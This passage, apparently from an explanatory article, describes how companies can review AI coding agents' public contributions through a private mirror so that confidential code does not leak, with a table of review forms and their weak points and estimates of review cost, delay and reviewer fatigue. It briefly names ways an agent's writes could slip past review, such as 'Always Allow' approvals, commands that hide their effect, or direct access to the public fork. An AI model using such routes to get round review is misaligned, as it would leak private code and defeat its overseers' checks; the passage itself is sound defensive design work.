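2. The mirror's rules require approval from a particular team, such as the company's open-source office or its lawyers.
3. If the reviewers find private code, keys or documents, somebody removes them. A "squash merge" then combines all the commits into one, so the deleted material isn't in the history that the company publishes.
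4. The app copies the approved change to a public fork, and the company opens a pull request to the original project from there.

The mirror fixes the timing problem because colleagues review the work before any of it is public. It also gives companies with managed accounts the link they need between private and public work. GitHub says developers can use managed accounts for the early work and ordinary GitHub accounts for the public fork and the final pull request.

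A company that uses a mirror can choose reviewers who know what to look for, although the mirror doesn't make private code easier to recognise. The company can have a payment engineer review any change the agent wrote with the payment code in its context, a check that an outside project's maintainers couldn't offer.

The company has to keep the agent from writing directly to the public side, because an agent that can push to the public fork can skip the mirror. The final pull request's description also needs a check, since somebody may write it after the internal review. If the project's maintainers ask why the change is necessary and an agent answers them directly, its reply is public at once. The company could have a person answer instead, or require approval for the agent's replies.

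| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Does it come before publication? | How a leak can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review of a public pull request | The proposed change and its discussion | No | It has already happened |
| Approval of each action | One action at a time | Yes | "Always Allow", or a command that hides its effect |
| Approval of safe outputs | The finished text or change | Yes | The reviewer doesn't recognise private text, or the log shows it |
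| Private mirror | The whole code change | Yes | Comments in the public thread, or direct access to the public fork |

### What earlier review costs

Review before publication can work well for a company whose agents write in public only occasionally. If they make 20 public writes a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, review takes an hour a day. At 10,000 writes a day, it takes 500 hours, or more than 60 people working full time. A company on that scale has to publish most writes automatically and have people read only a few, such as those flagged by a filter or made after an agent opened a private file.

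Delay may matter more than the hours reviewers spend. If a reviewer checks pending writes at 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., an answer the agent finishes at 4 p.m. waits 18 hours. That is tolerable for a contribution to somebody else's library, which may wait longer for its maintainers, but it removes much of the benefit of an agent that answers new issues within minutes.

Reviewers also get bored, because leaks are rare. If one write in 10,000 leaks private code, as in the filter example, a reviewer who reads 20 writes a day will see a leak about once every 500 working days, or two years. Few people stay alert for that long. The company can slip in an invented leak every week or two to keep the reviewer in practice and check that the review still works.

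An agent like the Aspire team's, whose token covers only two public repositories, doesn't need a confidentiality check. The check would add delay without protecting any private code.
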